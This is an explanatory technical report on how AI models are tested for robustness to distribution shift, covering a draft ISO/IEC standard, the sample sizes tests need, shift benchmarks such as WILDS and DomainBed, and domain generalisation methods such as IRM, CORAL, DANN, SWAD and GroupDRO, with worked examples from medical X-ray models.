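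ISO/IEC set no numerical threshold. The provider must derive one from the task, the domain, the context of use and existing good practice, and document its reasons. It should do this at the start of the project, but if it doesn't, it may choose a threshold during development in light of the model's baseline performance. A provider can therefore set the threshold when it already has a fair idea of what its model will score.

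After release, the provider regularly collects data from actual use and tests the system on it against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high. The draft also recommends checking a network again when it moves to hardware with different numerical precision, because the move can change its outputs even without retraining.

For changes that a tester can describe exactly, the draft offers a simpler test that needs no correct labels. The tester, for example, swaps neighbouring letters in a sentence or adds a random web address to the end of a social media post, and counts how often the model's output changes. The pass mark is a maximum failure rate.

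Some of the draft's other suggestions are poor ways to measure robustness to distribution shift. One is cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly splits a dataset, trains on one part and tests on the rest. ISO/IEC treat steady results across the splits as a sign of robustness, though they call the method a rough estimate. Random splits can't expose shortcuts, so splitting the data by hospital would be a better test. The draft also treats confident predictions as a sign of robustness, but a network can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike any it has seen.

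### Germany's German and Austrian German

The draft distinguishes in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within the domain of use, from OOD robustness, which concerns conditions outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English are in-domain problems because they all occur in Germany. Austrian German is OOD because its vocabulary and pronunciation differ. ISO/IEC note that the results of testing the system on Austrians help users understand what would happen if they used it in Austria, though such testing does not mean that the provider designed it for Austrians.

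The provider decides which conditions its product is meant to handle. If it declares that the product is for German as spoken in Germany, poor results with Austrian speakers are a limitation to disclose to users, while poor results with a cheap microphone are a defect. The AI Act's rules on representative data limit this freedom if the provider sells a high-risk system for use in Austria.

ISO/IEC don't consistently apply their own distinction between in-domain and OOD robustness. They define distribution-shift robustness as a model's ability to generalise to data from a statistically different distribution than its training data, which sounds like OOD robustness, yet they discuss it under the in-domain heading. This is partly understandable, because a hospital can be within the domain of use, since the provider sells to it, and still be missing from the training data. Researchers would call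 its X-rays out-of-distribution, while the provider would treat them as ordinary inputs.

The explanation fails for another of the draft's examples, in which a speech system designed for equal numbers of men and women ends up with 80% male users. Everyone still speaks the German of Germany, but the draft lists this as an OOD problem because the proportions have changed. If the system gets 94% of men's words right and 86% of women's, its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92.4%. With 80% women, it would fall to 87.6%. Accuracy within each group is the same in both cases, so the provider should report the two groups separately, whichever heading it uses.

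### How many cases does a test need?

Suppose doctors working without software are right in 82% of cases, and the provider's model is right in 90% under normal conditions. The provider allows accuracy to drop by at most 8 points, because after a larger drop the model would do worse than the doctors. The provider then tests the model on 2,000 X-rays from familiar hospitals and 400 from a hospital with a new scanner. Accuracy is 90% on the first set and 84% on the second, a drop of 6 points, so the model seems to have passed.

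But 400 X-rays are only a sample of those the new scanner will produce, and another 400 would have given a slightly different result. The usual approximation for the standard error of the difference between two proportions is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 2,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 400) ≈ 0.0195

Multiplying this standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.8 points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from roughly 2 to 10 points. The model passes if only the estimated drop must be below the 8-point threshold, but fails if the whole interval must be below it. The draft's rule compares the "measured performance drop" with the threshold, so on a literal reading the model passes.

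Under the literal reading, a model that should fail is more likely to pass if the test is small. A model with a true drop of 10 points has about a 17% chance of measuring below 8 with 400 shifted cases, and about a 36% chance with 50. Under the stricter rule, sound models often fail. With 400 cases, a model with a true drop of 6 points would fail about five times in six. In choosing between the rules, a regulator decides whether to make providers pay for larger tests or leave patients with the risk that a bad model passes.

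Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller set, so testing another 10,000 X-rays from familiar hospitals would hardly change the interval. The provider would need about 2,300 X-rays from the new scanner to bring the interval's upper end below 8 points, assuming the accuracies stayed the same. The problem is worse for rare diseases, because only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity. Zech and colleagues had just 39 pneumonia cases from Indiana, and a sensitivity of 84% measured on that few patients has a margin of error of more than 11 points either way.

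Even a test on 2,300 X-rays would measure performance at only one hospital with the new scanner. The interval accounts for chance variation in which patients arrived, but not for differences between hospitals. External validations of the Epic sepsis model disagreed so widely that a large test at one site could have given a precise figure that was wrong for most others. For a product with many customers, a moderate number of cases from each of ten hospitals is usually more informative than a large number from one.

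All of this assumes that the provider has correct labels for the new conditions, which may take doctors weeks to produce. Researchers have developed algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares them and finds that most work well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts, so they can't yet replace labelled data from the new hospital.

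### A small drop is not always good

A limit on how much performance may drop under shift makes sense only alongside a minimum level of performance on unshifted data, because a model that guesses at random has a drop of zero.

The result also depends on the baseline. The jointly trained pneumonia model's AUC was 0.116 lower on Indiana data than on data from its two training sources combined, but no lower than on Mount Sinai data alone. A provider could accurately report either comparison, so a standard that specifies the formula but not the baseline lets the provider choose between them.

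### What the research benchmarks sample

Researchers share benchmarks, fixed datasets on which anyone can compare models, so that they don't have to collect new data for every test. One benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and pixelation, each at five strengths. The score for each kind of damage is the sum of the model's error rates at the five strengths, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 scores. A result of 50% means that the model makes, on average, half as many errors as AlexNet. Providers can use this measure to compare models, but not to decide whether a model is good enough for a particular use.

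ImageNet-C meets the draft standard's requirement for data that differ only in the tested respect, because every corrupted image has an uncorrupted original. However, it contains only changes that someone could program.

WILDS consists of 10 datasets with real-world shifts. One has images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Developers train on three, use a fourth to tune the model, and test on the fifth. Another has photographs from wildlife cameras and tests on cameras at new locations. A third has satellite images from around the world, tests on later years and compares performance across regions. WILDS also includes sub-population shifts, which are often scored by the model's performance on its worst group. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that even methods that do very well on synthetic tasks still have large performance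 gaps on natural shifts.

Most high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, such as credit scoring, involve tabular data about people, not photographs. TableShift, a 2023 benchmark of 15 tasks with yes-or-no answers, comes closer to these uses, though most of its data is American. In one task, a model predicts which households receive food stamps, and the test households come from a region missing from the training data. Another task concerns the repayment of credit secured on a home. A European lender could use TableShift to choose between types of model but would learn little about its own customers.

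No benchmark covers all kinds of shift. NICO++, which introduced a collection of 200,000 images, measured covariate and concept shift in earlier datasets and found that they covered only a narrow range. The test images may also be in the web data used to train a large model. A benchmark is therefore mainly useful to a provider for rejecting weak candidates early. It cannot replace the two datasets in the draft standard, which have to represent the provider's own domain of use.

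### Effective robustness and accuracy on the line

When researchers compare many models on a benchmark, the more accurate ones usually do better under shift as well. This makes it difficult to tell whether a training method has improved robustness or merely produced a better model. Taori and colleagues addressed the problem in 2020 with a measure called effective robustness. They fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy under shift from ordinary accuracy, using models with no special robustness training. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the curve:

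effective robustness of f = accuracy of f under shift − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

Suppose typical models with 80% ordinary accuracy score 70% under some shift, and those with 90% score 82%. Model P scores 80% ordinarily and 73% under the shift, which is 3 points above typical, so its effective robustness is 3 points. Model Q scores 90% and 82%, so its effective robustness is zero. P also has the smaller drop, 7 points against 8. Yet Q is right more often in both conditions, and almost any hospital should prefer it. Effective robustness helps researchers see whether a technique improves accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, but it is a poor basis for a legal pass mark because it compares a model with other models rather than with what patients need.

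Taori and colleagues found that most of their image classifiers had little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, reported the same pattern on a wider range of data, including the wildlife camera and satellite images from WILDS. They plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy under shift, and the points lay close to a line. If this held everywhere, a developer could improve performance under shift by improving ordinary accuracy. Models would still lose accuracy under shift, but the most accurate model on ordinary data would also be the most accurate on shifted data. Miller and colleagues reported exceptions, including the tissue images from five hospitals, where the relationship was much weaker.

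### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Models that are more accurate on their training distribution are often also more accurate on shifted data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This is surprising if models rely on shortcuts, because the models that exploit a shortcut most should be the most accurate on the training distribution and the least accurate where the shortcut fails. Either harmful shortcuts are rare in real shifts, or the benchmarks don't contain them.

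Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Suppose, for example, that one model examines the lungs and is right 80% of the time at every hospital, while another relies on a shortcut that is right 90% of the time at the training hospital. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time at the test hospital, the shortcut model is more accurate at both, and the benchmark appears to confirm that better models generalise better. The ranking reverses only if the shortcut's accuracy falls below 80%. A benchmark without such a fall will favour the wrong model for hospitals where the shortcut fails.

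Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a real shortcut of this kind. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays, but many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on similar data but misses untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Testing the model at a second hospital would not expose the fault if that hospital also X-rays its patients after treatment, even if it uses a very different scanner.

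Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, a widely used suite of seven image datasets, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023) points out, for example, that the test images in the WILDS satellite dataset are several years newer than the training images, but were not chosen to reverse misleading associations in the training data. Some older datasets do reverse such associations, but they either include no new environment or, like a set of coloured handwritten digits, are too simple to resemble real use.

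Label errors can also break the pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* used established datasets, but hospital labels like those from Mount Sinai are often noisy. In experiments on coloured digits and satellite images, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that enough wrong labels in the training data can make the models with the highest ordinary accuracy do worst under shift. On the satellite images, this happened when models had memorised the wrong labels, and stopping training earlier prevented it.

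The other explanation, that harmful shortcuts are rare, has also become less convincing. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of common benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. They found such groups even in test sets that showed accuracy on the line overall, and some groups contained more than half of the examples. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

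Average accuracy can hide a model's weakness on a particular group. Suppose model R is more accurate than model S at the first hospital. At the second, R is right for 78% of one group of 600 patients and S for 80%. For the other 400 patients, R is right for 95% and S for 85%. Overall, R scores 84.8% and S scores 82%, even though R is less accurate for the larger group.

A search designed to find bad subsets will tend to find some by chance, so 75% is an extreme result, not a typical one. The finding is still hard to dismiss, because the subsets were often large and their examples shared recognisable features. Providers can respond by building test groups in which a suspected shortcut no longer works, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no chest tube, and applying the pass mark to each group separately. The draft ISO/IEC standard already requires providers to test each part of the domain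 of use against its own threshold, but they have to identify the right parts themselves.

### What can a general standard settle?

Tamponi and colleagues want standards for each sector, but they also want general standards to set shared principles, terminology and minimum requirements for evidence. The draft of Part 3 largely fits this general role. It requires providers to define the domain of use, choose a suitable metric, set the threshold before testing and justify their data, whether they sell speech recognition or X-ray software.

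It could go further without becoming sector-specific. It could state whether the estimate or the whole interval must stay below the threshold, and require providers to report the number of cases and sites behind each result. It could also require a minimum level of performance alongside the maximum drop, and separate results for each hospital or region. These rules would make it harder to pass with a tiny sample or a convenient baseline, though providers would surely find other ways to make their results look better.

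An 8-point limit made sense for the X-ray model because doctors without it were right in 82% of cases. The limit should be lower in a hospital with better doctors, and the comparison with doctors doesn't apply to a lender or an employer. Someone who knows the field has to decide how many additional errors are tolerable, and the draft currently leaves that decision to the provider.

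## Can training on several environments prepare a model for a new one?

A provider whose X-ray model loses too much accuracy on a new scanner can try to train a better model. It usually can't train on data from its next customer, because it doesn't yet know who that will be, but it may have X-rays from four or five existing customers. Domain generalisation uses the differences between such training domains to build a model for a domain absent from the training data. This is harder than domain adaptation, in which developers have unlabelled inputs from the new domain.

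ERM, the ordinary way to train, ignores where each X-ray came from. If L_e(f) is the average loss (a measure of error) of a model f on domain e, and there are E domains of equal size, the objective is:

minimise (1/E) Σ_e L_e(f)

Most domain generalisation methods change this formula by adding a penalty, weighting the domains differently or altering the training images. Each change relies on an assumption about what stays the same across hospitals.

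### Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a small experiment in which ERM fails despite having two training environments. The experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a random 25% of the labels, so even a model that read every digit correctly would be right only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour usually matches the label in the training data but usually contradicts it in the test data.

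| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The colour rule is right 85% of the time in training, so ERM favours it. The network trained with ERM scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. (No rule based on colour and shape can average more than 85% in training, so the network had probably memorised some images as well.)

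Weighting the two training environments differently would not help, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both. The only warning sign in the training data is that colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape's accuracy is the same in both.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) makes use of that warning sign. A neural network can be split into a featuriser φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM requires features for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment:

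minimise Σ_e L_e(w∘φ), provided that w is an optimal classifier for the features φ in every environment e

Each of these conditions is an optimisation problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced them with a penalty that is easier to compute:

minimise Σ_e [ L_e(f) + λ · (slope of L_e(s·f) at s = 1)² ]

Here the number s multiplies the network's raw output. The slope shows whether the loss in environment e would fall if the network became more confident or less confident. If the slope is zero in every environment, the network's confidence is right in all of them. The setting λ is the weight of the penalty.

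A network that classifies by colour should be 80% confident in one training environment and 90% in the other. If its confidence is 85% in both, it is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so it incurs a penalty in each. A network that classifies by shape should be 75% confident everywhere and incurs no penalty. Summed over the two environments, with the usual logarithmic loss, the colour rule's penalty is only about 0.015, while its loss is about 0.28 lower than the shape rule's. The shape rule can therefore have the lower total only if λ is at least about 19. With λ at 1, IRM would still produce a network that classifies by colour.

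Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given only grey images, which could not use colour, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM had removed most of the reliance on colour, even though nobody had specified colour as the problem.

The result is fragile, however. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that the original IRM code did no better than ERM on a different coloured version of MNIST, with either of two ways of dividing the data into environments. A greyscale model worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes further failures in variants where colour is the stable feature and the digit is not.

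### Making the domains look alike

An older approach is to train the featuriser so that its features have the same distribution in every domain. If nobody can tell from the features which hospital an X-ray came from, the classifier can't use the hospital as a shortcut.

CORAL compares the averages of the features and the way they vary together. If m_e is the mean of the features in domain e and C_e is their covariance matrix, the objective is:

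minimise (1/E) Σ_e L_e(f) + λ Σ_(pairs d, e) ( ‖m_d − m_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖² )

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) uses a second classifier, r, that tries to identify the domain from the features. If D_e is the loss of r on domain e, the objective is:

minimise over φ and w, and maximise over r: (1/E) Σ_e [ L_e(w∘φ) − λ D_e(r∘φ) ]

Developers usually implement this with a gradient-reversal layer between the featuriser and r. The layer passes the features to r unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient passed back to the featuriser. Each update therefore makes r better at identifying the domain and the features less useful for doing so.

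Both methods can remove information that doctors need. In the data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. A feature that detected pneumonia perfectly would therefore have a very different average at each site, so CORAL would penalise it and DANN would suppress it. C-DANN, a variant of DANN, matches features separately within each label, which avoids this problem if the labels mean the same thing at every site.

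CORAL and DANN can also fail to remove a misleading feature, such as colour in Colored MNIST. About half of the digits are red in both training environments, and only the relationship between colour and label differs. Because the distribution of colours is already the same, neither method penalises the use of colour. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the features within each label could in principle solve the task as well as IRM does, but would fail if the mix of digits also changed.

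### Changing the images

Data augmentation trains the model on altered copies of its images, such as crops, mirror images or versions with different colours. If T is a randomly chosen alteration, the objective is:

minimise the average loss of f(T(x)) against the original label y

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes data augmentation as a way to remove features. A model trained on digits in random colours can't rely on colour, so augmentation solves Colored MNIST if the developer knows that colour is the problem. A provider could likewise vary the contrast of its X-rays or paint over the metal markers. It also has to know which alterations leave the label correct. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which can itself be a medical finding.

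Generative models can produce changes that would be hard to program. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a text-to-image model to create training pictures that are difficult for the current classifier, retrains the classifier on them and repeats the process. The generator could make a "dog" difficult by drawing something that isn't a dog, so the method restricts it with reference pictures of each class. The team reports better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks where all the training data come from one domain. The approach depends on the generator already being able to draw the classes accurately, which is more likely for dogs than for rare lung diseases.

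### Averaging the weights

A trained network is a long list of numbers called weights. Training looks for weights with a low loss, and some solutions are more fragile than others. In a sharp minimum, a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. In a flat minimum, the loss stays low nearby. Data from a new hospital change the loss of every possible set of weights, so a solution with a wide margin on all sides is more likely to remain good. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, express this as minimising the worst loss within a distance γ of the chosen weights θ:

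minimise over θ: max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ of (1/E) Σ_e L_e(θ + Δ)

SWAD doesn't solve this problem directly. It approximates a flat solution by averaging the weights from many moments of a single training run, because the average tends to lie nearer the middle of a flat region. An earlier technique, stochastic weight averaging, takes a snapshot every c steps, starting at step m. As *SelfReg* (2021) sets out, k + 1 snapshots give the averaged weights:

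ω_average = (1/(k + 1)) · (ω_m + ω_(m+c) + … + ω_(m+kc))

SWAD takes a snapshot of the network's weights at every step. It starts when the loss on held-out training-domain data stops falling and ends when that loss begins to rise, so that it leaves out weights from before the network has learned the task and after it has begun to memorise the training data. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than any other of its size.

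Cha and colleagues tested SWAD on five image datasets. Average accuracy on unseen domains rose from 63.3% with ERM to 66.9% with SWAD, and accuracy rose on every dataset. Picking the best earlier method separately for each dataset gives an average of 65.3%, so SWAD also beat a combination that no developer could have chosen in advance.

### GroupDRO and what it needs from a provider

GroupDRO replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group g:

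minimise over f: max over g of L_g(f)

A group can be a whole domain, such as a hospital, but the method has worked best with groups that combine a label with a suspected shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting pictures of waterbirds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds, which makes four groups. Most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land. An ERM network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst group.

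GroupDRO did little by itself on two of the team's three datasets. A large network can memorise its training data and reach almost zero loss on every group, which leaves the worst group's training loss with nothing to improve. The errors appear only on new images. The team therefore stopped the networks from memorising, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. With early stopping, accuracy on the worst group was:

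| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs of celebrities) | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (whether two sentences contradict each other) | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping made ERM worse on the two image datasets, because a network that can't fit everything fails first on the rarest cases. For Waterbirds, it is therefore fairer to compare GroupDRO with ERM without early stopping, which reached 60.0%, and GroupDRO is still 26 points better. GroupDRO's average accuracy was between about half a point and 3 points lower than that of ERM under the same early stopping.

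To achieve these gains, GroupDRO requires a group label for every example during training, though not during use. To apply it to the collapsed-lung model that relied on chest tubes, the provider would have to know that tubes were a problem and have someone record whether each training X-ray shows one. Each further suspected shortcut multiplies the number of groups. For example, two diagnoses, with or without a tube, on five types of scanner make 20 groups.

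Every group also needs enough cases. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird over land. Suppose the provider has 20,000 X-rays, 2% of them show a collapsed lung, and 80% of those patients already have a tube. That leaves 80 untreated patients, the ones who most need a diagnosis. If the provider sets aside a quarter of them for tuning and a quarter for testing, 40 are left for training. With only 20 test cases, one more mistake changes the measured accuracy by 5 points.

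Small groups also generalise worse. In one GroupDRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding a term C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, so that training gives small groups more weight. This makes better use of rare cases but can't make up for a lack of them. GroupDRO also protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups used in training, so a model that does well on every one of those groups can still fail at a new hospital.

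### DomainBed

By 2020 dozens of teams had published domain generalisation methods, each reporting an improvement over earlier ones. To test whether the improvements were real, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, which runs every method on the same data with the same networks and the same amount of tuning. Two of its seven datasets are Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST with rotated digits. The other five are collections of ordinary pictures, including PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Terra Incognita, which has photographs from wildlife cameras.

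"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with eight specialised methods, including CORAL, DANN, C-DANN, IRM and GroupDRO. For each dataset, the study held back one domain for testing, trained on the others, and repeated this for every domain. It tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method and repeated the whole experiment three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

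ERM averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains. The best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, while IRM and GroupDRO did slightly worse than ERM, at 66.0% and 65.5%. On four of the datasets, ERM also beat the best published results for specialised methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found, scoring 85.7% on PACS, for example, against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often compared a new method with a weak version of ERM, so part of the improvement they reported came from the weak baseline.

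DomainBed doesn't prove that the specialised methods are useless. In six of its seven datasets, a new domain changes how the pictures look but hardly changes which label is right, so a sketch of a horse is still labelled "horse". Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted that ERM would do well in cases such as these, where people label pictures by looking at them, and that invariance would matter more when the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues later found that models don't score worse for using shortcuts on most DomainBed datasets, so removing a shortcut would barely improve a method's score. But a provider can hardly base a compliance case on gains that the field's standard test doesn't detect.

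### Choosing a model without target data

A developer has to choose many settings, including λ and the length of training. In ordinary machine learning, they try several values and keep the model that scores best on held-out data. In domain generalisation, the relevant held-out data would come from the new hospital, and by definition the developer has none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose the settings.

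The simplest way to choose a model is to hold back some data from every training domain and pick the model that does best on that data, which assumes that the new hospital resembles the old ones. Another is to leave out one training domain at a time, pick the settings that do best on the omitted domains, and retrain on everything. This assumes that the new hospital differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other. The last way, which they call the oracle, uses labelled data from the test domain. They don't consider it a valid way to compare methods, but it shows how much the choice matters.

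| Method | All seven datasets: held-out data | All seven: leave one domain out | All seven: oracle | Colored MNIST: held-out data | Colored MNIST: leave one domain out | Colored MNIST: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 29.0 | 58.3 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
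| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 |

(The scores are percentages. Those for Colored MNIST average over three runs, each with a different environment as the test, so they aren't comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment.)

On Colored MNIST, IRM does far better than ERM when models are selected with the oracle, but no better when they are selected on held-out training data. The original set-up shows why. Suppose a developer has trained a colour detector with a low λ and a shape detector with a high one. On held-out images from the training environments, the colour detector scores 85% and the shape detector 75%. If the developer instead leaves out one training environment and tests on it, the colour detector scores 80% or 90%, depending on the environment, and the shape detector still scores 75%. Both methods are legitimate, but both would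 select the colour detector and discard the shape detector, which is the good model.

Even with the oracle, IRM's advantage over ERM depends on one dataset. IRM's average over all seven datasets is 0.3 points above ERM's, but without Colored MNIST it is almost 2 points below.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. The rule needs its own assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and nobody can test that assumption in advance.

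A provider with data from five hospitals can train on three, tune on the fourth and test on the fifth, as in the WILDS tissue dataset. This keeps the fourth hospital's data out of training, where it could have improved the model, and it works only if that hospital's peculiarities resemble those of future customers. The provider should not tune and test on the same hospital, because that would make the performance drop look smaller than it is.

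### The theoretical case against IRM

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked whether IRM would work if a developer had unlimited data from each environment and could solve the optimisation problem perfectly. In their model, a label y of +1 or −1 generates two kinds of hidden features, and the observed input x is a function of both:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I), z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I), x = g(z_c, z_e)

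The features z_c, such as the effect of pneumonia on the lungs, relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The features z_e, such as a hospital's markers and exposure settings, also predict the label, but how they do so changes with the environment e. To generalise to every environment, a model should use only z_c.

If g is linear and there are d_e features of the changing kind, IRM finds the right model when there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, it relies on changing features. Some model that uses only changing features then satisfies IRM's conditions and has a lower training loss than the right model.

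For example, suppose two features, marker brightness and exposure, change between two hospitals and have equal noise. At the first hospital, ill patients' X-rays average 3 units higher on brightness and 1 unit higher on exposure than healthy patients' X-rays. At the second, the differences are 1 unit and 3 units. IRM would reject either feature alone because its difference varies between the hospitals. But the sum of the two is 4 units higher for ill patients at both, so it looks as stable as a real sign of disease. Adding a third hospital with differences of 0 and 1 would show that the sum isn't stable, because there it would be only 1 unit higher. With hundreds of changing features, a developer would need hundreds of hospitals to rule out such combinations.

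Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when relationships are non-linear, as in nearly everything neural networks do with images, a model can almost minimise IRM's objective and look nearly perfect on the training environments, yet still fail to improve on ERM elsewhere. In environments that differ enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ERM model. If the changing features reverse their relationship with the label, as colour does in Colored MNIST, its accuracy falls to almost zero. They extend these results to several related methods, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

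The non-linear result shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged that their guarantee for the linear case requires more environments as the model grows. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Two later papers, *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), propose alternative ways to learn invariant features and test them on Colored MNIST and other data.

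Colored MNIST is an unusually favourable case, though, because it has one obvious shortcut that varies in a simple way, and two environments are enough to reveal it. A provider can't count the features that vary across its X-rays, so it can't know whether five hospitals are enough.

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that no single classifier is best in every domain when there is concept shift between them. The method trains a separate classifier for each training domain. At a new hospital, it compares the general look of the images with that of each training domain and gives more weight to the classifiers from similar ones. For instance, if two training domains lie at distances 1 and 2 from the new one, their classifiers get weights of 73% and 27% under the simplest setting. The paper reports gains on the satellite and wildlife images from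 WILDS. The method needs a batch of unlabelled images from the new hospital before it can make predictions, and it fails if hospitals with similar-looking images have different diagnostic habits.

### Results on WILDS

DomainBed's cartoons and rotated digits have little in common with most high-risk uses, so results on the real-world shifts in WILDS are more relevant. *WILDS* (2020) compares ERM with CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO, and chooses their settings on a separate set of unfamiliar domains.

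| Task and measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from a new hospital, accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Photographs from new wildlife cameras, F1 score | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Online comments, accuracy on the worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Product reviews, accuracy at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |

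On nine of the ten datasets, none of the three methods clearly improved on ERM, and some did much worse. Scores for tissue images varied between training runs with a standard deviation of more than 6 points for every method, so the gap between ERM and GroupDRO there may well be due to chance.

The exception is the comments dataset, where the groups are known and the group with the lowest accuracy is small. GroupDRO raised accuracy on that group from 56.0% to 70.0%, which agrees with the results on Waterbirds. CORAL and IRM also raised it, but only because the researchers' implementation trained the network on more examples from the rare group. Even 70.0% is far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2% over all comments.

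On the satellite images, training on more relevant data helped much more than the specialised methods did. When the training set included some images from the later years used in the test, ERM's accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. The model had therefore done poorly because it lacked examples of the later images, not because they were too difficult in themselves.

### Which gains have held up?

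*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison, and it covers systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets, for recognising actions in video, diagnosing motor faults and judging the sentiment of what people say. The comparison includes 7,402 trained networks, and the settings were chosen with held-out data from the training domains. The paper concludes that the specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is consistently the best.

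Their results are a little more encouraging. On kitchen videos with sound, the best method, MBCD, scored 64.9%, compared with 59.8% for ERM. On the motors, MOOSA scored 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ERM. MOOSA trains the network on additional tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from its inputs and predicting one type of input from another. Its average accuracy was between 1 and 8 points higher than ERM's in all ten comparisons with several training domains. But MBCD came last on the motors, slightly below ERM, so a provider that chose its method from the kitchen results would have ended up with a slightly worse motor-fault detector than if it had used ERM.

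The gains are also small compared with the remaining gap to a network trained on data from the target domain. That network scored 99.9% on the motors. On a set of videos of humans, animals and cartoon characters, it scored 92.8%, about 22 points more than the best specialised method. All the methods were also vulnerable to faulty sensors. Blurring these videos lowered their scores by 8 to 13 points, and removing the picture altogether lowered them by 37 to 44. One method, SimMMDG, fell from second place to seventh when the video was blurred, so a good score on clean data from a new domain doesn't show that a system can cope with a failing camera.

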